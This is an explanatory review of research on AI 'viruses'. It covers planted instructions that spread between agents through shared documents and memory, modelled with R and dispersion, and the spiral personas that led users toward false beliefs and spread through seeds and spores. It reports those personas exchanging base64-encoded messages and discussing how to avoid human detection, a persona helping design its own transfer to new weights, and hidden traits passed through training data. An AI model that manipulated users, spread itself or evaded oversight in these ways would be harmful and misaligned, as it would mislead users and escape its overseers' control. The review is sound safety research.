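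A model's susceptibility also depended on the setting. GPT-5.4 resisted the belief in AI dominance in the coding teams, but in the chains it was about as susceptible to the action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with tasks of their own passed on less, mostly because carriers got distracted and forgot, much as someone with influenza infects fewer people by staying at home. The texts failed to spread on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one, and they call the threat real but currently limited.

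### Measuring R among assistants that share documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) studies assistants that never talk to each other. Each assistant works for one simulated person and has a private memory. The people exchange documents and ask their assistants to read or write them. A planted instruction can get from a document into an assistant's memory, and from there into the next document the assistant writes. In the main experiments, an outside service run by the attacker restores the full text at each step.

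The study separates two levels of infection. In the first, an assistant keeps only the attacker's goal. In the second, which the strict definition requires, it also keeps enough of the instructions to pass the goal on. In 36 settings with 3 to 12 people each, 98% of the assistants running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took up the goal, but only 71% kept enough of the instructions to spread it.

The epidemiological numbers come from three larger settings, each with 30 people, up to 60 time steps and three planted documents. The researchers ran each of four models once in every setting, for twelve runs in total. They traced each infection to the last suspect document the assistant had read, then counted how many others each infected agent infected. The average of these counts, R, was 1.66 for the 103 agents infected by step 15. For agents infected in steps 16 to 30, R was below 1 with every model, as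 expected when clean agents become scarce.

The dispersion, k, describes how unevenly hosts spread an infection. In the usual model, the number of others that one host infects has mean R and variance R + R²/k, so a small k means that a few hosts do most of the spreading. Over all runs, k was 0.79. Of the infected agents, 53% infected no others, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. Estimates of k for SARS and COVID-19 are roughly 0.1 to 0.6, so spread among the agents was a little more even than in those diseases.

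The generation interval is the time from a host's infection to the infections it causes. For a disease, it depends on both behaviour and biology, such as how fast the virus multiplies. Here the median was 9 or 10 steps for every model, although the models differed considerably in how readily they took up the text. The researchers attribute the figure mainly to the schedule of agents' turns. A slower schedule would have lengthened the interval even with the same models.

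R depends both on how likely an assistant is to take up the goal after reading an infected document and on how likely it is to read one. In the small settings, an assistant that read an infected document took up the goal with a probability between 0.69 and 1.00, depending on the model. The chance that a clean assistant's reading included such a document was lower, between 0.18 and 0.55, and depended partly on who read what. Some agents infected many more others than the rest did, partly because they were more widely read. The three largest spreaders, which infected 19, 16 and 12 others, were each the most widely read agent in their run. The model also made a difference, since on the same timetable no agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna infected more than three others.

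More basically, R = β/γ requires a recovery rate, but the infected assistants in the small settings showed no measurable loss of the text over 15 steps. If hosts never recover, the number they infect depends on how long the experiment lasts and how soon the clean agents run out. The 1.66 figure is therefore a count from runs of 51 to 55 steps and would probably have been higher in a larger population with more time.

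The three equations also omit the documents. One document directly infected 14 agents over 41 steps, long after its author had finished with it. Wiping an assistant's memory does not stop the next infected document from restoring the text. The text therefore spreads more like cholera, whose bacteria survive in water, than like influenza. Epidemiologists have models that include such a reservoir, and these would be better to borrow from.

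### How often a single introduction dies out

The formalism becomes more useful when it predicts something that nobody built into it. Even when R is above 1, an outbreak that starts from a single host can end there, because that host may happen to infect nobody. The projection in *AgentWorm* treats any R above 1 as a guarantee of an outbreak, which is true of the differential equations because they track averages and allow a fraction of a host to be infected.

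Let q be the probability that the line of infections from one host eventually dies out. If the host infects j others, all j of their lines must die out too, which has probability qʲ. Averaging over the possible values of j, with the mean and dispersion defined above, gives

q = (1 + (R/k)(1 − q))⁻ᵏ

With R = 1.66 and k = 0.79, starting from q = 0 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side gives 0.41, 0.53, 0.58 and 0.61, and the sequence settles at 0.64. The first value, 0.41, is the chance that the first host infects nobody, 0.53 is the chance that the line has ended by the next generation, and so on. About 64% of single introductions should therefore die out, even though R is well above 1.

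If all hosts were equally likely to spread the text, k would be infinite, the equation would become q = e^(−R(1−q)), and the answer would be about 33%. The average host infects the same number of others in both cases, but when a few hosts do most of the spreading, the first host is unlikely to be one of them.

This calculation doesn't depend on biology. Francis Galton and Henry Watson introduced this kind of reasoning in the 1870s to study how surnames disappear. If the prediction held for agents, it would show that agents and diseases share a mathematical model, not a mechanism. Still, the calculation gives a definite prediction that someone who knew only the average number of infections would not have made.

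The twelve large runs cannot test the predicted 0.64 chance that a single introduction causes no outbreak, because the researchers had arranged the sharing of documents so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach every agent. With three independent introductions each, about 26% of runs (0.64³), or about three of the twelve, should have produced no outbreak. Every run produced one, but the sharing arrangement could explain the difference.

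The small settings, which had only one planted document each, allow a rough check of the extinction formula. The last column of the table applies the formula to each model's R and k.

| Model | Small settings: runs reaching a fourth hop | Early R | k | Predicted extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24% | 1.32 | over 1,000 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 44% | 2.12 | 0.37 | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 1.57 | 1.18 | 61% |
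| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76% | 1.59 | 0.62 | 71% |

The formula predicts that the text will die out most often with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and least often with GPT-5.6 Luna. In the small settings, the text actually spread furthest with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and least far with Luna. This doesn't properly refute the formula, because the networks were different and each R comes from only 19 to 30 early infections, so a single agent can change it a lot. Without the agent that infected 19 others, the R for Kimi-K2.6 would fall from 2.12 to about 1.4. But the mismatch is a good reason not to apply R and k from one network to another.

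The pooled 1.66 also comes from early infections, while the pooled k seems to come from all 318 infected agents, including late ones that had few clean agents left to infect. Those late cases probably make the spread look more uneven than it was at the start. If so, 64% is too high.

A fair test would put one infected agent among several hundred clean ones, on a schedule set without regard to the outcome, and repeat this at least fifty times. R and k should come from separate runs, so that nobody can fit them to the result. In fifty runs, about 32 extinctions would be expected if spread is uneven and about 16 if it is equal, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

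The population has to be large because the formula assumes an unlimited number of uninfected agents. In a population of 30, an agent that infects 19 others has reached most of them, and separate chains of infection compete for the rest. Every outbreak in such a small population soon stops, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand how many infections count as an outbreak. The runs also have to last long enough. In the small settings, 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro could not show whether the chain would have died out, because they ended too early or with every agent already infected.

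### A bias that weakens at each hop

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studies a bias that the agents never mention, unlike the earlier examples, in which an observer could read and recognise the spreading text. The researchers instruct the first of six agents to favour a three-digit number, chosen because it shifts the model's answers towards a particular animal. The number 613, for instance, makes one small model more likely to name the lion as its favourite. The first agent talks to the second, the second to the third, and so on. The researchers discard the few conversations that mention the animal, then ask every agent for its favourite animal. The work builds on subliminal learning, in which a similar bias passes through training data.

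Talking about any number can change the answers, so the selected numbers should be compared with random ones. Averaged over ten selected numbers, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often as after random numbers, the second 6.3 times as often, and the sixth 2.1 times. The effect declined similarly for most other animals, but with the strongest number for elephants, the increase was 2.3-fold in the first agent and still 2.1-fold in the last. For the sixth agent, the difference between selected and random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

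A replicator's copies should be able to do what the original did, or new hosts would not keep the infection going. The bias reaches agents that had no contact with the source, but that alone doesn't show it is a replicator, because an effect that weakens with each transmission, like an echo, could also reach them.

The decline alone does not show whether the bias is copied intact or fades at each step, because the agents are arranged in chains. Each agent speaks to only one new agent, so it can infect at most one, and R cannot exceed 1. If a perfect copy passed on with probability 0.8 at each step, only 33% of chains would still carry it after five steps. The average effect would have fallen even though every remaining carrier had the bias at full strength. A fading signal would give a similar average by weakening in every chain.

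Examining individual conversations could show whether the bias replicates or fades. If it replicates, the last agents should fall into two groups, some as biased as the early agents and the rest unbiased, whereas if it fades, nearly all of them should be slightly biased. Another test is to start a new chain with a late agent that still shows the bias. If the bias replicates, it should pass down the new chain about as well as it did near the start of the old one.

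For comparison, *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a test of the attack without the outside service, on a smaller DeepSeek model. Agents that held the text left it out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop, and out of about 65% at the second and third. Where the text survived, the instruction to pass it on was word for word the same in 72–80% of cases. The text was thus mostly either lost whole or passed on with that instruction intact, as one would expect of a replicator that often fails to copy.

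In *Thought Virus*, the best candidate for a replicator is the number, which the agents usually repeat to one another, and the liking for lions would be a symptom. This would explain why the effect weakens with distance from the first agent, since that agent is instructed to love the number and the others only come across it in conversation. Weckbecker and colleagues also expect a layout with one central agent to be especially vulnerable because every agent would be close to the source, which makes sense if the signal fades with distance. On the present evidence, "fading signal" is a safer description than "virus", which implies more than the averages can support.

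### Immunity that comes from an instruction

The strongest protection in the chain experiments was a paragraph that Papadopoulos and colleagues added to the agents' standing instructions, warning about patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. It almost stopped infection, and it remained effective against new texts the researchers developed to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the infectious text from its files.

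In the equations, a warning counts as immunity, because they don't specify where protection comes from. An agent that cannot catch the text leaves the susceptible group. If the warning works perfectly and a randomly chosen fraction v of agents has it, R becomes R(1 − v), which is below 1 when v is greater than 1 − 1/R. For R = 1.66, that is about 40% of agents. Vaccination programmes use the same calculation, and an experiment that warned 20%, 40% and 60% of a large population of agents could test whether it applies to them. If a few widely read agents do most of the spreading, warning them first should bring R below 1 with a smaller share of agents warned.

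The biological mechanism, however, does not carry over. Unlike the immune system's record of a particular pathogen, the warning describes a whole class of messages in advance, takes effect at once and disappears if someone deletes the paragraph. It is closer to a notice telling people not to drink from a well. It gives no reason to expect protection to fade over years, or a mild attack to protect against a severe one.

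Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the same texts without being warned, presumably because of its training, which makes it more like a species that a virus cannot infect. Even this kind of resistance can depend on context. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when the file describing its character was empty.

Recovery doesn't have to bring immunity either. The epidemic account that Wu and colleagues propose does not require lasting protection after an agent returns to safe behaviour, and the *AgentWorm* projection lets cleaned agents catch the text again. The closest thing to acquired immunity appeared in the chain experiments, when one infected agent, after talking to a warned one, wrote itself a note about how the text had deceived it and resolved to be more sceptical. Such a note keeps a record of the attack after the context is lost. Exposing agents with such notes to the same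 text again, and then to a different one, would show whether the notes protect them and how specific the protection is.

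## Personas described as parasites

Papadopoulos and colleagues deliberately planted their texts among agents. In 2025 something similar seemed to happen without a plan and through people, when users copied messages from their chatbot conversations and posted them where other users and chatbots would read them. Some writers call the characters in these messages parasites. This is a stronger claim than calling them infectious, because a parasite also lives off its host and harms it.

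### The spiral personas of 2025

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Adele Lopez describes a family of AI personas that claim to be self-aware and write at length about recursion and "the Spiral", an image that stands for consciousness, growth and the unity of AI systems. Many use alchemical symbols. Lopez found almost no examples from before January 2025, a small number over the next few months and a sudden increase at the start of April.

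A case typically began when a user of GPT-4o, which answered most ChatGPT queries at the time, announced that the AI had "awakened". The user later introduced the persona on Reddit, and posts written mostly by the AI replaced those about the user's earlier interests. Some users and their AIs then started a project, such as a forum, a campaign for AI rights or a manifesto meant for the training data of later models. Lopez warns that the timing varied a lot and that the order sometimes differed.

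Users also shared texts meant to spread the personas. A seed is a short prompt that brings out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A spore records one particular persona so that its user can restore it in a new conversation or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

Lopez calls a persona a parasite only if it harms its user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, and thinks most personas do. Reported effects on users range from preventing suicide to causing it.

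### Limits of the sample

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and avoided AI tools in case they corrupted the results. In the comments under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reports 115 recorded cases and guesses that the true number is between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. In a March 2026 follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez writes that about 30% of cases led to a project.

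Lopez found nearly all these people through their posts. Someone who had the same conversations and told nobody would not be in the sample, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often such a persona gets its user to spread anything. The 30% is a share of people who were already posting. Lopez also used spirals and symbols to recognise cases, so an equally persistent persona interested in investment advice, for example, would probably have gone unnoticed.

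Lopez names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. Lopez had no comparison group, so these are impressions of who was in the sample rather than measured risks. Lopez also had few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the model first brought up awakening.

The finding that GPT-4o started the vast majority of cases may partly reflect how widely it was used. Lopez cites an estimate that it handled 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it would have started most ChatGPT cases even if every model were equally prone to this. The timing is better evidence of GPT-4o's role. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, but the cases became common only in April 2025, just after a 27 March update that Lopez considers the main cause. Another possible cause is the 10 April update, which let ChatGPT remember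 past conversations, although the increase seems to have begun before it.

One of Lopez's observations is evidence against contagion. Some users were upset to find that strangers had published "their" private insights, which Lopez takes as a sign that the themes arose separately in most conversations. If they did, the cases are similar because they share a cause, probably in the model.

### Harm and the route of transmission

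Lopez used parasitism mostly as a description. *Persona Parasitology*, which Raymond Douglas published in February 2026, asks what it predicts.

Douglas treats the text as the replicator, and the persona only as a symptom, because a user who posts a persona's manifestos is clearly the parasite's host, and the same should be true of the model. This is awkward for anyone worried about the welfare of AI systems, because if people are more willing to copy the messages of a persona that seems to be in pain, such personas will become common whether or not they feel anything.

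The predictions rest on a trade-off from the biology of parasites. A parasite that takes more from its host can make more copies of itself, but it loses them if the host dies too soon. Let h be the rate at which harm removes hosts, m the rate at which hosts drop out for other reasons, and β(h) the rate at which a host spreads the parasite at that level of harm. The reproduction number is then

R = β(h) / (m + h)

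If β rises with harm but levels off, following β(h) = bh/(a + h), then R is highest at h = √(am). With invented values of a = 0.2 and m = 0.05 per week, the parasite does best at h = 0.1 per week, where R is 2.2b. At ten times that level of harm, R falls to 0.8b because hosts drop out within a week on average.

The result changes if the host leaves behind something that keeps infecting others. If a user's posts do this for 20 weeks after the user drops out, R becomes β(h) × (1/(m + h) + 20). The same tenfold increase in harm now nearly doubles R, from 8.9b to 17.5b. Douglas applies this reasoning to four transmission routes.

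| Route | Biological counterpart | Who has to stay functional | Harm to users that Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long relationship between one user and a persona | direct contact | the user, for weeks or months | low, perhaps even a benefit |
| Promotion on Reddit, Discord and similar sites | an intermediary that carries the parasite | the user, for long enough to post | higher |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | contaminated surroundings | nobody, once the text is online | highest |
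| Messages between AI systems | direct contact between AI hosts | the AI systems only | uncertain, since nothing selects against harm to people |

Three parasitologists read the essay and found it broadly sensible as parasitology. It is less clear whether the trade-off applies to personas, because it requires the transmission rate, β, to rise with harm. In an infection this happens because the parasite uses the host's resources to copy itself. But a persona could take up a user's evenings without doing much damage, or damage the user without leading them to post anything. Nobody has measured the link between transmission and harm, and without it the route of transmission is weak evidence about harm.

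A long relationship with one user is also an odd case, because the persona infects no one new. Douglas can answer that models are hosts too and that each new conversation is a new infection. But then low harm helps the persona keep a user, and the essay needs a separate argument about how it gains others.

It is at least possible for personas to spread through training data. According to *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and described it in two obviously bogus papers, and language models later presented it to users as a real disorder.

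### Four predictions for 2026

Douglas's most testable prediction is that strains will diverge by transmission route within about a year. Some would maintain long relationships and others would burn out quickly. Some would be suited to Reddit, others to Discord, and some would appeal to people with no interest in mysticism. At a minimum, seeds should mostly produce more seeds, and spores more spores.

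If the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, with the same dynamics, imagery and kind of user, Douglas would take that as evidence against strong selection. If individual personas commonly use several routes, that would count against the usefulness of parasitology. Douglas adds that a small population passes through few generations in a year, so strains might need longer to separate, but accepts that the parasite view would then be of little use for prediction.

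The routes were mixed at first. Lopez decoded a conversation between two personas in base64, a simple way of encoding text, and found a plan to post short videos three times a day, comment on Reddit daily and publish two articles a week, while testing seeds on several systems. The prediction is that it will become less common for a single pair to plan on using several routes.

The second prediction is that features that help a persona spread will persist, including the wish for continuity between conversations, campaigning for AI rights and sharing seeds. Spirals and alchemical symbols should be less stable. But Douglas allows that spirals may be functional, and points out that religions keep some of their imagery for thousands of years. These allowances make it hard to say whether the spiral's survival would count against the prediction. The wish for continuity is also a poor test, because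 a model imitating a human-like character whose memory vanishes after each conversation would probably express that wish anyway.

The third prediction is that personas will evade countermeasures, perhaps within months of a developer's attempt to suppress them, by becoming subtler or moving to unmonitored channels. Lopez had already found encoded messages and talk of avoiding human detection, so further examples would only weakly support the parasite view. That view makes the more specific prediction that evasion should come from selection among many variants rather than from careful reasoning.

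The fourth is that harm will split into very mild and very severe cases, with fewer in between. Douglas is particularly unsure of this, and public posts would be a poor test of it. People rarely post about quiet, harmless relationships, and dramatic ones attract attention, so a sample of posts would understate the mild cases.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements that test any of these predictions. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, from August, still gives the spiral "centre stage" in communities interested in AI sentience, but it cites Lopez's 2025 post for this and reports no new count, so it is not new evidence for uniformity.

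A fair test of the parasite view would use one search rule that does not mention spirals to collect posts from 2025 and late 2026. Coders who did not know the dates would record each persona's transmission route, imagery, audience and signs of harm. If the parasite view is right, these traits should vary together in the later sample, and more strongly than in the earlier one.

### Explanations without a parasite

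The harm may not require a replicator. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of one user and one chatbot that tends to agree with the user's beliefs. The simulated user weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires but can still become confident of something false, even when the chatbot is limited to stating facts or the user knows it may be flattering. No text passes to a third party in the model. The model explains how someone could come to believe in an awakened AI, but not why so many people's AIs talked about spirals.

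The models' training could explain that. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. On this account, an update to GPT-4o may have made a mystical character easier to bring out. Lopez has confirmed that GPT-4o will produce Spiralism without a seed and with little encouragement. Similar imagery turned up when Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other. A pseudonymous blog post, *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), points out that models trained on overlapping text are not independent sources of evidence, so they can agree without transmission.

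A commenter under Lopez's post suggested prions as a better comparison than viruses, and Douglas's essay also mentions them. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same kind misfold. It passes on very little information, because the other proteins could already take that shape. If seeds work this way, they trigger a tendency the model already has rather than transmitting the persona. Selection would then have little heritable variation to act on, so the prediction about strains would have no basis.

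Another commenter on *Persona Parasitology* objects that these personas do not evolve by natural selection, because developers produce them by gradient descent, the usual training procedure, and copying a file of weights introduces no errors. The objection about copying does not apply to Douglas's argument, in which the replicator is text, and text changes easily as people and models rewrite it. The objection about training is stronger, because the personas became common within weeks of an update, which left little time for selection to shape them. Selection could still have worked on the seeds afterwards, but Lopez reports that users and personas designed and tested seeds deliberately, which is closer to product development.

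Language models can also plan, so a model that can guess what will persuade its reader may improve a message in one step, where a parasite would need many generations of blind variation. A reply in the same discussion compares the process to cultural evolution, giving the example of food preparation. People refined their methods over centuries without knowing why they worked, and the results were better than any one person could have reasoned out. The same may be true of seeds, but this is a guess, as the reply's author says. Transcripts would help to show whether planning or selection is responsible. If it is planning, successful changes should follow a discussion of why they might work. If it is selection, there should be many failed variants and no such discussion before the successes.

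The decline in cases is the closest thing to a test so far. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, and retired it there on 13 February 2026, as OpenAI (2026) had announced two weeks earlier. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Lopez noticed a slowdown from August but estimated that cases were still increasing. A December recount found that about half of the tracked accounts had stopped posting about spirals. A commenter under Douglas's essay believes that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone.

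Apart from the recount, these are informal impressions. The recount has a problem too, because Lopez chose the accounts when they were most active, and some users would have lost interest anyway.

Even a well-measured decline would fit both accounts. If the personas were a peculiarity of GPT-4o, they should disappear with it. The parasite view also predicts a fall, because the most susceptible host has gone. The accounts differ in how many new cases they predict among people who never used GPT-4o. A single-model explanation predicts almost none, whereas a pattern that spreads should reach some of these people through seeds. In 2025 Lopez found no direct report of another model "waking up" for someone who had not used ChatGPT, with one possible exception, a man who seems to have used only DeepSeek. A count of such cases in 2026 would be more informative than the total number of posts.

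### A persona copied to new weights

In April 2026 Douglas posted an experiment on whether a persona of this kind could arrange its own transfer to another model. The researchers took an "Awakened" persona from Reddit, written as a page of instructions about recursion and becoming, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it favoured that identity. They then told this model what fine-tuning can do and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask it what a successor should preserve. Claude turned the answers into a specification, which the two models used to produce 50 conversations. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on only those conversations.

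To measure the result, the researchers had each model rate seven descriptions of what it might be on a scale from −2 to +2, without the persona's instructions in its context. The score is the rating of the Awakened identity minus the average rating of the other six. It was −1.08 for the original GPT-4o, +0.88 for the model they had trained and +1.38 for the offspring. Each figure comes from four trials. When they trained Llama 3.3, a model from another company, on the same 50 conversations, its score rose only from +0.25 to +0.42.

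The researchers also showed the parent 50 pairs of answers, one its own and one from another model, and asked it to pick its own. When both models had the persona's instructions in context, the parent picked correctly against its offspring 58% of the time. This is not statistically different from guessing, but with only 50 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%. Against an untrained GPT-4o with the same instructions, the parent was right 22% of the time, so it could tell the two apart but usually mistook the untrained model's answer for its own. A copied page of instructions was therefore enough for a model to pass for the persona, and the training mattered mainly when the instructions were absent.

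This experiment involved only one generation of copying, and the researchers chose the goal, supplied the tools and ran the training. A replicator's copies must make further copies, but the offspring did not. There were no competing variants for selection to act on. A model specified the persona by answering questions about what to keep, so the experiment is better evidence for the planning objection than for evolution by selection. It does suggest that a persona can move into new weights, which a user cannot achieve by pasting a spore into another chatbot.

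### The precedent of memetics

The idea that culture replicates and evolves in patterns is much older than chatbots. Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 for a cultural counterpart of the gene, and memetics, the field that grew from it, faced many of the same objections. In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002), Bruce Edmonds, who builds computer simulations of societies, asked its supporters for a conclusive case study, a theory of when memetic models are appropriate, and a simulation in which a memetic process emerges. In *The revealed poverty of the gene-meme analogy* (2005), he concluded that memetics had failed. He argued that its central analogy had not explained or predicted anything beyond what other approaches could, and he thought it had obscured more than it had clarified.

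Conversations with AI systems remove one obstacle to the case study, because a chat log records the exact words, in order and with the time, while nobody can inspect the copy of a tune or a belief in someone's head. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore and 13 co-authors collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. However, these people came forward because of the harm, and their logs don't show what happens to a message after it leaves the chat.

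Logs alone do not show that one post descends from another. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces six popular themes on Moltbook by searching for keywords, finding the earliest post that contains them and checking whether the account behind it posted at irregular times, which suggest a human was involved. This method can show that a person probably started a theme. But an agent that later mentions consciousness may not have read the first post, since the subject is common in its training data.

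Timing can sometimes show whether a message is spreading on its own. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed a message on Moltbook that told agents to repost it and save it in their memory. Seven synchronised accounts made most of the posts, and some other agents obeyed. The other agents stopped posting it when the seven did, so the seven were broadcasting the message and it was not sustaining itself by passing from agent to agent.

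The parasite account also leaves out the person who decides to post. In a comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the blogger nostalgebraist compares the post to an account of Christianity that describes a text infecting people and never mentions what Christians believe. Someone who thinks that a conscious being needs help has an ordinary reason to spread its message, and may be misguided without being a host. Another commenter replied that claims of sentience will spread whether or not they are true, so their spread can be studied separately from their truth. Nostalgebraist agreed, but did not accept that it can be studied separately from what the claims say. Without an explanation of why people pass on one message and ignore hundreds of others, the account cannot be used to predict which message will spread. This objection is close to Edmonds's, and more data will not answer it unless someone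 uses the data to test a prediction that depends on replication.

One such test would borrow from Hintze's text genomes, in which harmless errors passed to the offspring. Researchers could write several versions of a seed that differ only in trivial details, such as the name of a minor character, and start a separate chain of conversations from each. At each step a model would write the seed for the next. If the differences remain after five or six steps, seeds carry heritable variation that selection could act on, as the parasite view requires. If all the chains drift towards the same spirals, the prion is the better comparison.

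## Infection and inoculation through training data

In Douglas's copying experiment, the offspring learned its persona from conversations that two models had written to convey it. Training data can also pass on a trait that nobody would notice by reading the data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. It is probably the best evidence that one model can infect another through training.

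### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

In a typical experiment, researchers give a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls." They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard every answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction, but after fine-tuning it names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. The researchers also fine-tune a control student on numbers from a model without the instruction, to measure how much of the change comes from training on numbers of any kind.

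*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with about 30,000 lists from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the share of answers naming the owl rose from about 10% to 25%. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) tested politicians as well as animals and found a much larger effect. The control student, a version of the Qwen model, named Donald Trump in 0.06% of answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in 78%.

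The same reproduction found a smaller effect in Google's Gemma and almost none in Ministral, even though teacher and student always shared a base model. Qwen students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. This reversal doesn't fit the infection metaphor, in which a trait might fail to spread but should not become its opposite.

Ordinary text, like numbers, can transmit a teacher model's preferences to its students. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher paraphrase ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. Students trained on the paraphrases showed a preference for the teacher's favourite animal that rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of that animal.

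*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, the trait passed from teacher to student only if the two shared a base model or had closely matched behaviour. Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem that helps explain this.

### What one small gradient step implies

Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and that the teacher's training on the trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the table of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on each answer to the unrelated questions. The teacher's answers then change by about JΔ_T. The student takes one gradient step, of size η, to reduce half the squared difference between its answers and the teacher's. Its weights change by

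Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together weight by weight and add up the products:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The result is a square, so it cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's new trait affects its answers to the unrelated questions at all. If the teacher's change was a gradient step that strengthened the trait, the student's step also strengthens it, at least slightly. The proof holds even if the questions have nothing to do with the trait.

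It requires both models to have the same J. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) states that the tables are identical because the models start from identical weights.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as identical copies of a network with two weights, a and b. The weight a is the network's preference for owls, and the network outputs the number a + b. Training the teacher raises a by 0.1, so its output also rises by 0.1. The student is then trained to match that output. Both weights contribute equally to the output, so a gradient step can close the 0.1 gap by raising each weight by 0.05, which gives the student half of the teacher's added preference for owls. If the student were instead a different network, in which a is still the preference for owls but the output is b − a, the step that closes the same gap would raise b and lower a, so the student's preference for owls would fall.

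The theorem covers less than the experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that it guarantees the direction of the student's first step, but later steps start from different weights and could go in other directions. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas many teachers only have an instruction in their context. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises other work that helps to explain these cases. That work found that such an instruction has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar list.

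Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the gradient explanation holds over many training steps. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three spare outputs that stood for no digit. The student trained only on those spare outputs, using images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. Its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the gradient explanation, at least in a small network, because blocking the proposed cause eliminated the effect.

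### Can host specificity rescue the infection account?

In the invented example of ten pairs, a rival account did better than the infection metaphor alone because it required the models to share a base. The gradient account explains why a shared base is needed, so the early failures between different models counted in its favour.

More recent results are less consistent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in their random starting weights or original training data. The table gives the share of students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than every control student, and the median percentage-point gain among those students.

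| Teacher and student | Pythia: share | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same random start, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different random start, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, "different data" means the same texts in a different order. Only the models in the first row share a starting point in the theorem's sense, because the other pairs had already diverged during their original training. Transfer was usually far stronger in that row, but it exceeded chance in every row.

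This refutes the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must start from the same weights. It is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a shared start is enough to produce a small push towards the trait. Tang and colleagues found another possible cause, which is how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained within the same Pythia model, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Perhaps models that learned from similar text associate some of the same numbers with the same words.

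In another form of training, the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. The trait passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model did not consistently help. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, so the signal is not entirely hidden. When the researchers removed the animal names, almost none of the trait passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

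Host specificity, with occasional jumps to new hosts, describes the table well, but it doesn't specify which models count as the same species. If kinship between models determines susceptibility, transfer should weaken as they become less alike. Pythia roughly follows that pattern, but in OLMo, pairs with nothing in common transferred slightly better than pairs with the same random initialization. Without a rule for measuring kinship in advance, host specificity is compatible with both results.

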